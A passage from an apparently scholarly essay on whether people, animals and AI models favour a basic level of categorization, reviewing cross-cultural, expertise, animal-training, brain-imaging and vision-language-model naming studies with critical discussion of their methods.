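The names may have given the students a clue. "Red oak" and "white oak" are recognisable as kinds of oak, while "oak" doesn't contain the word "tree". A student could infer from the names alone that "oak" marks an important category. The Michigan study included animals that the students had almost certainly never encountered, such as a white-collared Bengal tiger, and they still had no trouble generalising from it to Bengal tigers. In the other study, the researchers ran a further experiment with 30 Americans to remove the advantage that such names gave the folk genus. They still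 concluded that language was partly responsible for the students' expectations.

Atran and colleagues think language can't be the whole explanation. Someone can learn from a name that oaks form a category, but the name can't explain why that person expects oaks to share a hidden nature that controls how they grow and which diseases they catch. Atran and colleagues propose that people everywhere are disposed to expect this of living things, specifically at the rank of the folk genus, and that this disposition may have evolved.

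Their results fit this proposal but don't require anything innate. The students grew up speaking a language whose earlier speakers knew oaks well, and their teachers told them that an oak is a kind of tree. They may have inherited their expectations along with the word. The agreement between students and Itza' would then still depend partly on the structure of the world, since someone once had to notice that oaks go together. But the students would not have found that structure themselves, and a mind with no such predecessors would not have their help.

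### One basic level or several

If the Berkeley results also hold for other American students, these students favour the life form when they name a tree and the folk genus when they guess about its diseases, so they don't use a single level for everything. Medin, Lynch and Solomon (2000), in *Are There Kinds of Concepts?*, conclude that different levels are useful for different tasks, and that basic-level categories may not be a special kind of category.

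The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou suggested dividing the basic level in two. One level would serve perception and depend mainly on shape, because the visual system extracts an object's rough shape before its details. The other would serve reasoning and communication, and carry more information. People can tell from an animal's outline that it is a bird, but they can guess its diet better if they know whether it is a hawk or a sparrow. The division would also explain why people first recognise a chicken as a chicken rather than as a bird. A chicken's shape is unusual for a bird, so its outline is enough to identify it.

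For things like chairs, whose shape shows what people can do with them, the level people favour for naming and recognising may be the same as the level they favour for guessing. The two levels differ when things look alike to someone but differ in ways that matter, as oaks and maples do for a city student. Learning to see the difference can make the levels match again. Medin and colleagues suggest that experts may favour the same level for all three tasks.

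Whether another mind has a basic level may depend on the task, which makes the question harder to answer. A creature that recognised things by sonar might favour broad categories when avoiding obstacles and narrow ones when choosing food.

### Different groupings of the same animals

People who agree on the folk genera may still group them differently. When Coley and colleagues asked the Itza' to sort local mammals, many put monkeys, kinkajous and coatis together because they live in trees, and left the otter by itself because it lives in water. Students in Michigan sorted mammals mostly by size and shape.

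The two groups also reasoned differently. The researchers described one disease that affects wolves and deer and another that affects wolves and coyotes, and asked which was more likely to affect all other mammals. Students chose the disease of the more varied pair, here wolves and deer, on 96% of such questions. The Itza' did so on only 35% of similar questions about local animals. One woman thought that a disease of rats and mice would spread more easily than a disease of tapirs and squirrels, because rats and mice live close together, whereas tapirs and squirrels would probably need something like a bat to carry the disease to them. The Itza' understood the value of a varied sample, since they preferred to judge a load of corn by cobs from two different bags. But they judged diseases by how they would spread through the forest rather than by how the animals are classified.

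Some Americans reason the same way. Among tree experts in the Chicago area, taxonomists chose the more varied pair of trees on 86% of questions and landscapers on 71%, but park maintenance workers on only 27%. Many of the maintenance workers expected a disease of birches to spread to other trees because cities plant many birches and birches get sick easily. On this test, a person's work predicted the answer better than culture did. All three groups knew a lot about trees, so their amount of knowledge can't explain the difference.

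### Bottles and jars in three languages

Speakers of different languages can group manufactured things differently when naming them, even where they see much the same similarities. In 1999, Barbara Malt and her colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name 60 ordinary containers, such as bottles and jars, and to sort them by similarity. The names grouped the containers in markedly different ways across the three languages. For example, the things English speakers called bottles did not all share a name in Spanish. The speakers' judgments of similarity agreed much more closely than their names did.

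Spanish and English speakers may group the same containers together but name them differently, which is a problem for anyone who uses names to find out how people categorise things. The difference in names probably comes from the history of the two languages. For example, a manufacturer may have introduced a new container under an old name, and later speakers had to learn the exception. The mismatch between French and Dutch words for containers may have a similar explanation.

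The result also limits what the basic level can explain. "Bottle" and "jar" are about equally broad and both seem basic, so speakers of two languages could favour the same level and still disagree about which things belong in each category. Similarity judgments are better evidence than names of what the speakers have in common, but those judgments may depend on having hands that can grip a bottle by the neck and kitchens to keep it in, as all the speakers did.

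### How the four views fare

The findings on naming and speed are the strongest evidence against the view that the world sets the basic level. Birdwatchers and dog experts saw the same robins, but the birdwatchers mostly called them robins and the dog experts mostly called them birds. The experts did discover real differences that novices had missed, as defenders of the view can reply, but this means that the world provides the categories without determining which one a person will favour. The Itza' and the students give the view better support because they favoured the same rank for inference, though that agreement may depend on names the students inherited.

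Lakoff argues that the basic level depends on the human body. This helps explain why "dog" remained so easy for experts, since dogs have a common shape for experts and novices alike. But it can't explain why "beagle" became just as easy for experts, who had the same sort of eyes and hands as everyone else. Lakoff's view has to include what people have learned as well as how they are built.

The evidence from experts gives the most support to the view that similar circumstances produce similar categories. Tanaka and Taylor's results mostly confirm what Rosch and colleagues had suggested about experts in 1976. But the inference task counts against a simple version of the view. The Itza' and the students favoured the same level despite living in very different circumstances, though the researchers had expected them to differ. A defender can say that names and schooling made the students' circumstances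 more like those of the Itza' than they appeared, but nobody had said so in advance.

The results are weaker evidence about whether minds start with broad categories. Experts took about 105 milliseconds longer to confirm "animal" than "dog" or "bird" in their own field. This doesn't contradict Macé's finding that people detect an animal first, because the experts were matching pictures to words and took much longer to respond. Rogers and McClelland's network could explain why experts became faster with narrow names, since practice in telling beagles from collies should move the network's patterns of activity for the two breeds further apart. Testing whether experts also start with broad categories would require making them respond under time pressure, which Tanaka and Taylor did not do.

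Everyone in these studies had human eyes, hands and brains, and grew up among adults who named things. Any of these, or the world itself, could explain why people agree, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a bat or an alien would do. Their disagreements are more informative. Dog experts and birdwatchers have the same kind of body and live among the same animals, but they differ in how readily they see a robin as a robin, so the world alone can't fix the basic level. Different senses could easily make more difference than ten years of a hobby.

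## Whether animals have a basic level

Many animals have senses very different from people's, and they aren't taught words as children are. If the structure of the world is enough to make "bird" and "chair" easy categories, a pigeon should find them easy too.

In the usual experiment, an animal sees two photographs on a touchscreen, for example a bird and a horse, and gets food for touching the bird. Once it chooses well, the experimenter switches to photographs it has never seen. An animal that had only memorised the old pictures would have to guess, so a good score on the new ones, which psychologists call transfer, suggests that it has learned something about birds in general. The experimenter then compares how long narrow, middle and broad categories take to learn and how well they transfer.

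Roberts and Mazmanian made this comparison in 1988 with pigeons, squirrel monkeys and people. Their three tasks were to tell kingfishers from other birds, birds from other animals, and animals from everything else (Vonk, 2013, *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla*). People found all three easy. The pigeons and monkeys learned the broadest task but failed to learn "bird" even with extra training, according to *Concept formation in American black bears, Ursus americanus* (Vonk, Jett and Mosteller, 2012). "Bird" was basic for the Berkeley students in 1976, so the animals did worst at the level people favour.

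However, Kendrick, Wright and Cook found in 1990 that pigeons could learn to tell birds from mammals if the training included enough examples, in their case 35.

### Apes and bears

Jennifer Vonk and Suzanne MacDonald gave similar tasks to a young gorilla called Zuri in *Natural concepts in a juvenile gorilla (gorilla gorilla gorilla) at three levels* (2002), and to orangutans in 2004. The apes had to tell their own species from humans and from other primates in the narrow tasks, primates from other animals in the middle task, and animals from everything else in the broad task. Zuri learned all the tasks and could do them with new pictures, but like the pigeons she had most trouble with the middle level. The orangutans learned the narrow and middle categories quickly and found the broad one slightly harder. Some chose primates reliably within three sessions of ten trials.

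That was so fast that Vonk wondered whether the orangutans had learned anything or simply liked pictures of primates. In 2013 she tested Zuri and four of the orangutans with a task in which liking one category would not help. Each ape touched a photograph and, about three seconds later, had to choose which of two others matched it. In the first experiment, matching photographs showed primates of the same species or family, such as two lemurs. In the second, they showed animals of the same class, such as a stingray and a blenny, which are both fish. The table gives each ape's average score over the five categories in each experiment and the number of sessions the ape took to do reliably better than chance, which was 50%.

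| Ape | Species or family: score | Sessions | Class: score | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molek (orangutan) | 73% | 2 | 77% | 2 |
| Abby (orangutan) | 71% | 6 | 70% | 4 |
| Dinding (orangutan) | 65% | 4 | 65% | 6 |
| Dinar (orangutan) | 60% | 18 | 68% | 2 |
| Zuri (gorilla) | 69% | 6 | 66% | 14 |

Only Dinar's scores differed reliably between the two experiments, and he was still learning the matching task during the first. Abby did both experiments at the same time and scored equally well in each.

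The same photographs were used in every session, so the apes could have memorised which ones went together. Vonk argues against this because they generally did no better on combinations they had seen before. But in the first six sessions of the class experiment, Abby scored 82% on old combinations and 49% on new ones, and Dinding scored 78% and 59%. Only Molek and Dinar did reliably better than chance on new combinations. The evidence that apes can match a stingray with a blenny the first time they see them together therefore comes mainly from two orangutans.

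The bears were three adult siblings, Brutus, Bella and Dusty, at a zoo in Alabama. They learned five distinctions, each with a first set of photographs and then two or three new sets. A bear moved on when it scored at least 80% in four consecutive sessions or at least 90% in two. The averages below come from the bears' individual results.

| Rewarded category and alternative | Sessions to learn the first set | Score in the first session with each new set |
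|---|---|---|
| Black bears, not humans | 24 | 68% |
| Polar bears, not other bears | 33 | 69% |
| Primates or hoofed mammals, not the other | 28 | 73% |
| Carnivores, not other animals | 25 | 73% |
| Animals, not other things | 23 | 67% |

These figures give no sign of a favoured level. Dusty started with the broadest category, learned it in only 12 sessions and scored 90% on his first try with the last set. Brutus never transferred it to new pictures, but his training stopped for over a year while the bears moved to a new enclosure.

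Vonk and colleagues also checked how much the bears were relying on memory. They mixed old pictures from all five tasks, so that a primate might be right in one pair and wrong in another. Dusty still scored 95% and Bella 75%, which they could hardly have done without remembering individual pictures. With a similar mixture of new pictures, none of the bears did better than chance at first, and they needed 36 to 45 sessions to learn it. They usually needed fewer for a set that followed a single category, so the categories did help.

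The results don't follow a pattern across species. Pigeons, squirrel monkeys and the gorilla had the most trouble at the middle level, orangutans had little trouble there, and two chimpanzees that Vonk's team tested had the most trouble with the broadest category. The species may really differ, but with so few animals it is hard to tell differences between species from differences between individuals. The middle level also varied from study to study, since "primate", unlike "bird", is broader than the name people would normally use. Vonk follows earlier studies in treating "mammal" as a middle-level category, but acknowledges that it is broader than "dog".

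### The same pictures at two levels

The comparison is fairer if the animal sorts the same photographs at both levels. In *Effect of between-category similarity on basic level superiority in pigeons*, Lazareva, Soto and Wasserman (2010) describe a 2004 experiment in which their team trained four pigeons to do this. Each bird learned 32 photographs, eight each of cars, chairs, flowers and people. All the objects were on a plain grey background, and the four categories had the same mix of colours, so the birds could not sort them by colour alone.

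On half the trials, four buttons appeared beside the picture, one for each category. On the other half there were two, one for cars and chairs and the other for flowers and people. A bird looking at a car had to peck the "car" button when there were four buttons and the "car or chair" button when there were two. A bird that guessed would be right 25% of the time with four buttons and 50% with two, so the team corrected for this before comparing the levels.

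The pigeons learned "car" and "chair" faster than the broad category that combined them. Across seven stages of learning, they needed an average of 4.3 sessions at the basic level and 8.7 at the broad one. For flowers and people, the averages were 7.6 and 6.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On new photographs, the birds were right 68% of the time with four buttons (the basic level) and 71% with two (the broad level). Corrected for guessing, their accuracy was higher at the basic level overall.

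The pigeons' mistakes may explain why flowers and people differed from the other two categories. When a bird was shown a flower or a person and pecked one of the three wrong buttons, it chose the other of these two categories 47% of the time, against 33% by chance. If flowers and people look alike to pigeons, the birds should find it hard to tell them apart and easy to group them together.

To test this, Lazareva and colleagues first measured how similar the categories looked to eight other pigeons that had not learned the buttons. These birds got food for pecking at any of the 40 pictures in a set. Then the food continued for only eight pictures from one category, for example eight cars, and stopped for the other 32, which were eight different cars and eight each of chairs, flowers and people. The table shows how the birds divided their unrewarded pecks.

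| Rewarded pictures | Other cars | Other chairs | Other flowers | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cars | 44% | 15% | 19% | 22% |
| Eight chairs | 14% | 35% | 30% | 21% |
| Eight flowers | 11% | 21% | 50% | 18% |
| Eight people | 17% | 20% | 22% | 41% |

The pigeons saw cars and chairs as very different, but chairs and flowers as fairly similar. The team then trained four new birds with the same photographs and kinds of button, but put cars and people in one broad category and chairs and flowers in the other. This time the pigeons learned both broad categories faster than the basic ones.

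The pigeons learned to group cars with people sooner than they learned to tell them apart, though few people would consider the two a natural kind. Changing the pairs reversed which level the pigeons learned first, so neither level had an advantage of its own. Similarity doesn't fully explain these results, because cars and people were only slightly more alike to the pigeons than flowers and people, yet only the first pair gave the broad level a clear advantage. Similarity does explain the older results quite well. Birds look more like other animals than animals look like cups and landscapes, which would make "bird" harder to learn than "animal". Adults face the same difficulty when they take longer to spot a dog among other animals than an animal among other things.

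It may also explain what happens when pigeons have less time to look. In *Effects of stimulus duration and choice delay on visual categorization in pigeons*, Lazareva and Wasserman (2009) showed the pictures more briefly to the four birds from the 2004 experiment. The birds' performance suffered most when they had to tell flowers from people. The result fits the view that minds recognise broad categories first, but we would also expect it if the two kinds look alike and take longer to tell apart.

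### What training leaves out

In all these experiments, researchers decided which things the animal should treat as the same. The experiments therefore mostly test whether another mind can learn human categories when taught, which is the last of the four questions about whether it would share them. For example, Scientific American describes a 2013 study in which dogs reliably picked out pictures of other dogs, whatever the breed and without help from smell. Dogs can evidently group a chihuahua with a Great Dane. But without training, they may be more interested in the difference between dogs they know and dogs they don't, or between dogs and other animals that compete with them for food.

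The choice of photographs matters as much as the choice of categories. Members of a narrow category tend to look alike, so an animal can often recognise them by a single feature such as colour. Yet the bears' slowest task was one of the narrowest, telling polar bears from other bears. Vonk and colleagues thought the first set of photographs was hard because many of the polar bears were far away. With closer photographs, this might have been the easiest task. The photographs may also show only a small part of a broad category. In *Scene Gist Categorization by Pigeons*, Kirkpatrick, Bilton and colleagues used pictures of beaches and streets to teach pigeons to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. A pigeon could do this by learning what beaches look like, without any broader category of natural places.

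Pigeons may not see a photograph as a picture of something. Cameras and screens reproduce colours for human eyes, and a pigeon's eyes differ enough that a picture of a flower may not look much like a flower to it. Pigeons can still sort pictures correctly by using whatever visible difference predicts food. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) discuss an experiment with upside-down, blurred and scrambled pictures, in which pigeons relied on different visual features for different categories. Cook and colleagues' own work suggests that pigeons can tell birds from mammals partly by the angle of the body. A pigeon that does this sorts most of the pictures as a person would, but it might put a kangaroo with the birds.

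### Monkey and human brains

Recordings of brain activity avoid one of these problems, because they can show which pictures an animal's brain responds to similarly without anyone rewarding the animal for grouping them. Researchers can show a monkey and a person the same pictures and check whether two pictures that produce similar activity in one brain also do so in the other. They can make this comparison even though nobody can match a monkey's brain cells one by one with a person's.

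Kriegeskorte and colleagues made this comparison in 2008 for the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Vonk describes the work as evidence of a common code in the two species. In both, activity in this region differs between living and lifeless things, and between groups within these categories. She adds that Connolly and colleagues found a gradient from insects to primates that roughly follows how closely the animals are related.

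This is good evidence that monkeys and people would draw many of the same boundaries, but similarities alone don't determine which level a mind prefers. Suppose that in both brains the activity for two terriers differs by 1 unit, for a terrier and a poodle by 2, for a dog and a cat by 5, and for a dog and a chair by 9. A mind that treats things as the same when they differ by less than 3 units will group dogs together, while one that allows differences of up to 7 will put dogs and cats in a single category of animals, so the two minds favour different levels even though the similarities are identical.

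The activity in this region can't settle the matter for people either, since a person may recognize that something is an animal before recognizing that it is a dog, and still call it "a dog". Monkeys are also a limited test of how far other minds would agree with ours, since they are close relatives of people and have similar eyes.

### Looking for a preference

To find out which level an animal favours, an experimenter would have to let it decide how far a category extends. The experimenter could reward a pigeon for pecking at a single picture of a terrier, then show it other terriers, other dogs, cats, birds and chairs without rewarding or correcting it. If the pigeon pecked at all the dogs but hardly at the cats, it would have drawn the boundary where people do. If its pecking faded gradually as the pictures became less like the terrier, it would have a sense of similarity but no obvious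 preferred level.

The experimenter would also need to measure beforehand how well the pigeon can tell each pair of pictures apart. Otherwise, a sudden drop between dogs and cats might only mean that the chosen cats looked unusually different. A similar drop would also have to appear with other starting pictures, such as a robin or a chair, since one sharp boundary wouldn't establish a general preference for categories of a certain breadth.

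Lazareva and colleagues' experiment with eight pigeons came fairly close to this. Food depended on the individual picture, so the birds gained nothing by treating all cars alike, but they still wasted more pecks on other cars than on anything else. This is some evidence that pigeons see cars as a group without being taught to. The grouping was much weaker for chairs. Birds that got food for certain chairs gave 35% of their wasted pecks to other chairs and 30% to flowers. The experiment didn't separately test narrower groups, such as armchairs, so it can't show whether the birds favoured the basic level over a narrower one.

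Other studies have looked at what animals do before any training. Vonk reports that Murai and colleagues let infant monkeys, chimpanzees and humans get used to things from one category, then checked whether something from another attracted their attention. All three seemed to notice the differences between mammals, furniture and vehicles. These are broad categories, so the result fits the view that minds start with broad distinctions, but it doesn't show whether the infants would have noticed a change from dogs to cats just as easily.

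An animal may also prefer the members of a category without preferring to categorize at that level. In Vonk's later study, a chimpanzee named Joe chose carnivores over hoofed animals more often than chance in his first session. He could evidently tell them apart, but he may have just liked looking at carnivores, as a person can like spaniels and still call them dogs.

The result may also depend on what the animal stands to gain or lose. A pigeon may do well to flee from anything shaped like a hawk, so the same bird could show a broad category in an experiment that used danger and a narrow one in an experiment that used only food.

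## Whether models trained on human language have a basic level

Pigeons and bears in category experiments learn without words, whereas language models learn mostly from what people have written. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can do the picture-naming task that gave the most one-sided results in 1976. If it calls a terrier "a dog", it agrees with people, but it may have picked up the word from them.

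### Naming 28,250 pictures

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, gave a task of this kind to two fairly small models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo. The pictures came from Ecoset, which has about 1.5 million images in 565 categories, such as antelope, anchor and balloon. The researchers randomly chose 50 images from each category and asked the models to describe the main subject of each "in minimal words". An answer counted as basic if it contained Ecoset's name for the image's category.

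In a second run, the team prompted the model to name the kind of expert who deals with the object, claim to be one, and then describe the object. They expected fewer basic-level names because human experts use more specific names in their own field. The table gives the percentage of basic-level answers, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Pictures and prompt | Llama | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| All, ordinary prompt | 60.3% | 52.3% |
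| All, expert prompt | 54.4% | 49.2% |
| Living things, ordinary prompt | 63.0% | 54.0% |
| Other things, ordinary prompt | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| Living things, expert prompt | 60.0% | 48.9% |
| Other things, expert prompt | 51.3% | 49.4% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level. They reason that people use the basic level most, so a model that uses it more than half the time shares the human preference. But the 50% threshold is arbitrary. With three levels to choose from, the most used level could account for only 40% of the answers. If the standard is human behaviour, 50% is far too low, since the students in 1976 used basic-level names about 99% of the time.

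The method of counting makes the percentages hard to interpret. A model that answers "plane" when Ecoset's name is "airplane" gets no credit, while "kitchen chair" could pass as basic because it contains "chair". The paper also puts all other answers in one group, so the 40% of Llama's answers that missed the basic name could be broader names, narrower names, synonyms or mistakes. A preference for "dog" means that "animal" and "terrier" are both less common, but the paper doesn't count broader and narrower names separately.

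Two features of the test favour basic-level names. Ecoset's creators chose its categories partly by how often people use the words, so a model can do well just by using common words. The models were also told to be brief. When Sawyer and colleagues left out that instruction, the models often wrote long descriptions that mixed levels, such as "passenger plane" followed by "plane", and showed no clear preference.

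The paper also contains statistical errors. It compares percentages with a z-test, in which a value above about 2 conventionally counts as significant, but the printed z-values don't follow from the printed counts.

| Comparison | Llama, printed | Llama, recomputed | Molmo, printed | Molmo, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and expert prompts | 77 | 14 | 17 | 7 |
| Living and other things, ordinary prompt | 38 | 7 | 30 | 4 |
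| Living and other things, expert prompt | 50 | 14 | 9 | below 1 |

By the paper's own test, the expert effect and the difference between living and other things under the ordinary prompt are still significant, but they are small, between about 3 and 6 percentage points. The test also treats every image as independent, although 50 images share each name, so a model that uses a synonym for one category can fail on all 50. If all the images in each category passed or failed together, Llama's test value of 7 for living things would fall to about 1. The true value is probably between the two.

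The expert effect is much weaker in Llama than in people. Tanaka and Taylor's experts used narrow names 36 percentage points more often in their own field than outside it. Llama used basic names 6 points less often with the expert prompt, and the paper doesn't show that narrower names replaced them. Answers were limited to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the expert prompt made the model use some of these to introduce itself. In one example it called itself a "Marinier" before describing a black anchor with a yellow rope. If the limit cut off some answers before they named the object, the resulting drop in basic names would look like an expert effect.

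### When a broad answer hides a narrower one

A better score would separate answers that are too broad from answers that are wrong. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring precision and recall. Suppose the right answer is "terrier", in a taxonomy that runs from living thing to animal, dog and terrier. Precision is the share of the answer's categories that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct categories that the answer includes. "Dog" and "animal" both have a precision of 1, but "dog" has a recall of 3/4 and "animal" has a recall of 2/4. "Poodle" scores 3/4 on both measures because only the breed is wrong.

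To use these scores, a researcher must first place each answer in the taxonomy. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues placed 416 answers about plants and animals by hand and compared automatic methods with the result. Searching for a category's name inside the answer gave the right place for only 24% of them, and the best method was right for 47%. This shows how unreliable word matching can be, but it isn't an estimate of the error in Sawyer's study, because the taxonomy they used had thousands of species.

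A model that answers "dog" may prefer that level or may be unable to tell the breed, and even perfect scoring would not show which. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the second. When 18 models classified the same organisms at different ranks, their average accuracy fell from 73% for the phylum to 55% for the class, 25% for the genus and 12% for the species. Part of the fall is due to the mix of images. Half showed chordates (mostly animals with backbones), so a model that always answered "Chordata" would get 50% for the phylum. But the drop from class to species is too large to explain this way.

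On more familiar subjects, however, models often give a broad name when they could give a narrower one. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, asked Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, to name flowers, dishes and pets. Another model judged how specific each answer was. The team then tried three ways of getting narrower names: telling the model to be specific, taking the best of 64 answers to each picture, and training it further on 3,000 pictures of birds.

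| Answer | Ordinary prompt | Told to be specific | Best of 64 | After training on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name or narrower | 39.5% | 51.2% | 74.2% | 69.0% |
| Slightly too broad | 4.3% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Much too broad | 39.4% | 22.4% | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| No answer | 1.4% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 15.4% | 16.8% | 1.6% | 15.2% |

Angheben and colleagues take the best-of-64 result as evidence that the model has the narrower knowledge. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge chose the best of the 64 answers by comparing them with the correct one. A model that guessed at random among 40 breeds would name the right one at least once in 64 tries about 80% of the time.

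The training on birds is better evidence. It rewarded an answer only if it was correct and about as specific as the best of the model's ten attempts at the same picture. Afterwards, when the model gave one answer per picture, the share of exact names for flowers, dishes and pets rose from 39.5% to 69%, with no increase in mistakes. Pictures of birds can't have taught it the names of flowers, so it must already have been able to connect many of these pictures with their narrow names. On cars and aircraft, where the exact answer might include a model number, answers that were much too broad fell from 75% to 5%, but wrong answers rose from 8% to 15%.

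These results suggest that the model often answered "flower" out of habit when it could have given a more specific name. They don't show that its habitual answers were at the basic level, since "dog" and "animal" would both count as far too broad for a Samoyed.

### Boundaries and similarities

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 40 language models group things internally with how people grouped them in experiments from the 1970s. In those experiments, people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as chair in furniture. A model represents each item as a long list of numbers. The team used k-means, a standard clustering program, to sort these lists into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the clusters and the human categories, the models typically reached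 about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size.

The models did much worse on typicality. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models the similarity between an item and its category's name correlated only weakly with such ratings (below 0.2).

Both results concern category boundaries and typicality, and neither tests whether a model has a basic level. The researchers fixed the number of clusters in advance, so the models could not produce broader or narrower ones. Categories such as furniture are also superordinate for people.

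A third part of the study comes closer, because it varied the number of clusters. It scored each set of categories by adding the number of bits needed to specify an item's category to the average spread of items within a category. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively while people preserve more meaning. But they measured spread in the models' own representations, and k-means forms clusters by minimising that spread, so the human categories were almost bound to score worse.

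The same score could in principle locate a favoured level, which would be the one with the lowest score. If we describe each of the eight things in the shed with a list of 22 ones and zeros, the score is 3.25 for furniture and tools, 2.5 for middle categories such as "chair", and 3 for the narrow ones, so the middle level is favoured. But doubling every number in the lists makes the spread four times as large. The middle level then scores 4 and the narrow level, still at 3, is favoured instead, even though the same things still resemble each other. As with efficient vocabularies, the result depends on a prior decision about how much weight to give detail.

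Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied categories below the basic level. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of dog, pasta and other things, covering 187 basic-level words in all. For dog and pasta, at least 10% of participants agreed on 31 kinds, but for sunflower they agreed on only one. Eight models then did the same task. The best model had 70 billion parameters, and 82% of the expressions it produced occur in a large body of Italian text, compared with 53% for the weakest. Many of the expressions that don't occur there imitate real names. For example, one model extended the pattern of *abete rosso* (red fir) to a "red California fir" that doesn't exist.

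The models' lists agreed poorly with people's overall, though food was the easiest subject for both and plants the hardest. A model with such patchy knowledge is less likely to be wrong if it says "fir" than if it names a particular kind of fir, which is a reason for it to use the broader word. However, the researchers supplied the basic-level words, so the study doesn't show which level a model would use on its own.

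Several teams have used an odd-one-out task, in which a person or a model sees three things and picks the one that fits least well. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects from models. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, which grouped the objects much as people do, though not identically. Models that take images matched human choices more consistently than models that take only text, according to Xinhua (2025). *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) still had some success using representations learned from text alone to predict people's choices about pictures, although accuracy stayed below 68%, the maximum possible given how much people disagree with each other.

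In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) separated such choices by how broad the comparison was. They tested a range of vision models before and after training them to imitate human judgments. The table shows how often the models agreed with people; guessing would give 33%.

| Comparison | Models before | Models after | Agreement between people |
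|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between classes | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models were already good at telling classes apart. This is unsurprising for those that had learned from images people had sorted into classes. The models did worst on broad comparisons. One classifier represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit, apparently because of their colour, texture or background.

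This complicates the view that minds learn broad distinctions first and keep them. Saxe's network learned that a canary and a salmon both move, so its training favored grouping them. Training a classifier only on the labels "canary" and "salmon" does not favor grouping them, because the labels don't indicate anything the two have in common. Whether broad distinctions come first may therefore depend on what a network is trained to predict.

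After the extra training, pictures from the same basic-level category tended to move closer together in the models' representations, and pictures from different superordinate categories moved apart. This answers the last of the four questions by showing that models can learn the human arrangement from people's judgments. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models had done before this training.

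Like the recordings from monkey brains, these studies measure similarity, which doesn't determine whether one level is favoured. Evidence that a model nests one category inside another doesn't determine this either. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for individual units in a language model that respond to particular concepts. Of the units that responded to all of dog, cat, horse and cheetah, 42% also responded to "animal", far more than in the comparison sets. The model evidently connects dogs with animals, but it could do this without favouring either category.

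### How a model can inherit the level

Suppose people captioning pictures of terriers use the word "dog" in 70 of every 100 captions, "terrier" in 25, and "animal" in five. A model that learns to predict these captions will give "dog" a probability of about 0.7. If it always chooses the most probable word, it will answer "dog" every time, and so use the word more consistently than the people who wrote the captions. It would do this even if storing every breed took up none of its capacity and it had no use for a category of dogs.

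As with Roger Brown's pineapple, the relevant frequency is how often people use a name for that kind of thing, not how common the word is overall. Brown's objection to explaining names by frequency doesn't apply to a model in the same way as to people. Whatever made people favour "dog" also shaped the text the model learned from, so the model can copy the preference without sharing its cause. Treating the model as a second mind that independently favours "dog" would therefore count the human evidence twice.

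Angheben and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the training data, where general names are much more common than specific ones. Training on human feedback could add to the effect, since Sawyer and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that use basic-level names.

Two other studies fit this account. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compared language models with versions also trained on images. The images helped the models use their knowledge of taxonomies but left that knowledge much the same, so most of it probably came from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only on text don't recover the sensory and movement-related features of concepts. If people favour "chair" because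 of how chairs look and how people sit on them, a text-only model that favours the word has probably learned to do so from people's writing rather than from those features.

This makes inheritance likely, but it doesn't rule out a separate cause within the models. For a network with limited capacity, "dog" might also be a useful compromise between "animal" and "terrier". The habit is easy to change, but that doesn't prove it is shallow, because people also switch to "dalmatian" as soon as another dog is in view. Both explanations predict that a model trained on human text will say "dog".

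### Holding word frequency equal

To separate them, a researcher could teach a model invented names for invented objects, as Murphy and Smith did with people in 1982. The objects should not look like anything with a familiar name, and their features could follow the same pattern as those in the shed, with most of the distinctive ones at the middle level. The researcher would make up meaningless names of equal length, assign the names to the levels at random, and then ask the model to name new pictures freely.

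The names cannot be equally frequent both overall and for each picture. If each picture of a thing in the shed appears equally often with each of its three names, each of the two broad names occurs four times as often as each of the eight narrow ones. If each name occurs equally often instead, each picture appears with its narrow name four times as often as with its broad one. The researcher would therefore have to run both versions. A model that only copied frequencies might favour the broad names in the first version or the narrow names in the second, but copying frequencies would not explain a preference for the middle names in both.

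If the model preferred the middle-level names both times, the next step would be to move the distinctive features to the narrow level and see whether the model then preferred the narrow names. It would also help to repeat the test with a network that had never learned from human text, because a model trained on it might have picked up a general habit of choosing names of medium breadth and could apply that habit even to objects nobody had seen before.

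The training on birds comes fairly close to this test, because it changed how specific the model's answers were without teaching it the names of the flowers and dishes. But the names were real words that people use with very different frequencies, and the training rewarded specific answers, so it can't show which level the model would have favoured without that reward. The artificial agents of Ohmer, Duda and Bruni learned from data in which the levels were equally common, but the data lacked the uneven arrangement of features that might have produced a preference.

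## Whether networks find such categories without human names

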